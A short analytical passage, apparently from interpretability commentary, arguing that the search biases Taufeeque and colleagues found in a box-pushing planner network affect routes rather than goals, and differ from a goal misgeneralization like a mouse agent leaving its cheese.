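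A learned planner can have biases that come from how it searches rather than from its current target. Taufeeque and colleagues consider this network a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a learned goal through its own internal search. But the biases they describe affect which route a box takes to a target, and they did not measure whether the network favours targets in one part of the board. A preference for "down" in a tie is also much weaker than a tendency that takes the mouse away from its cheese.
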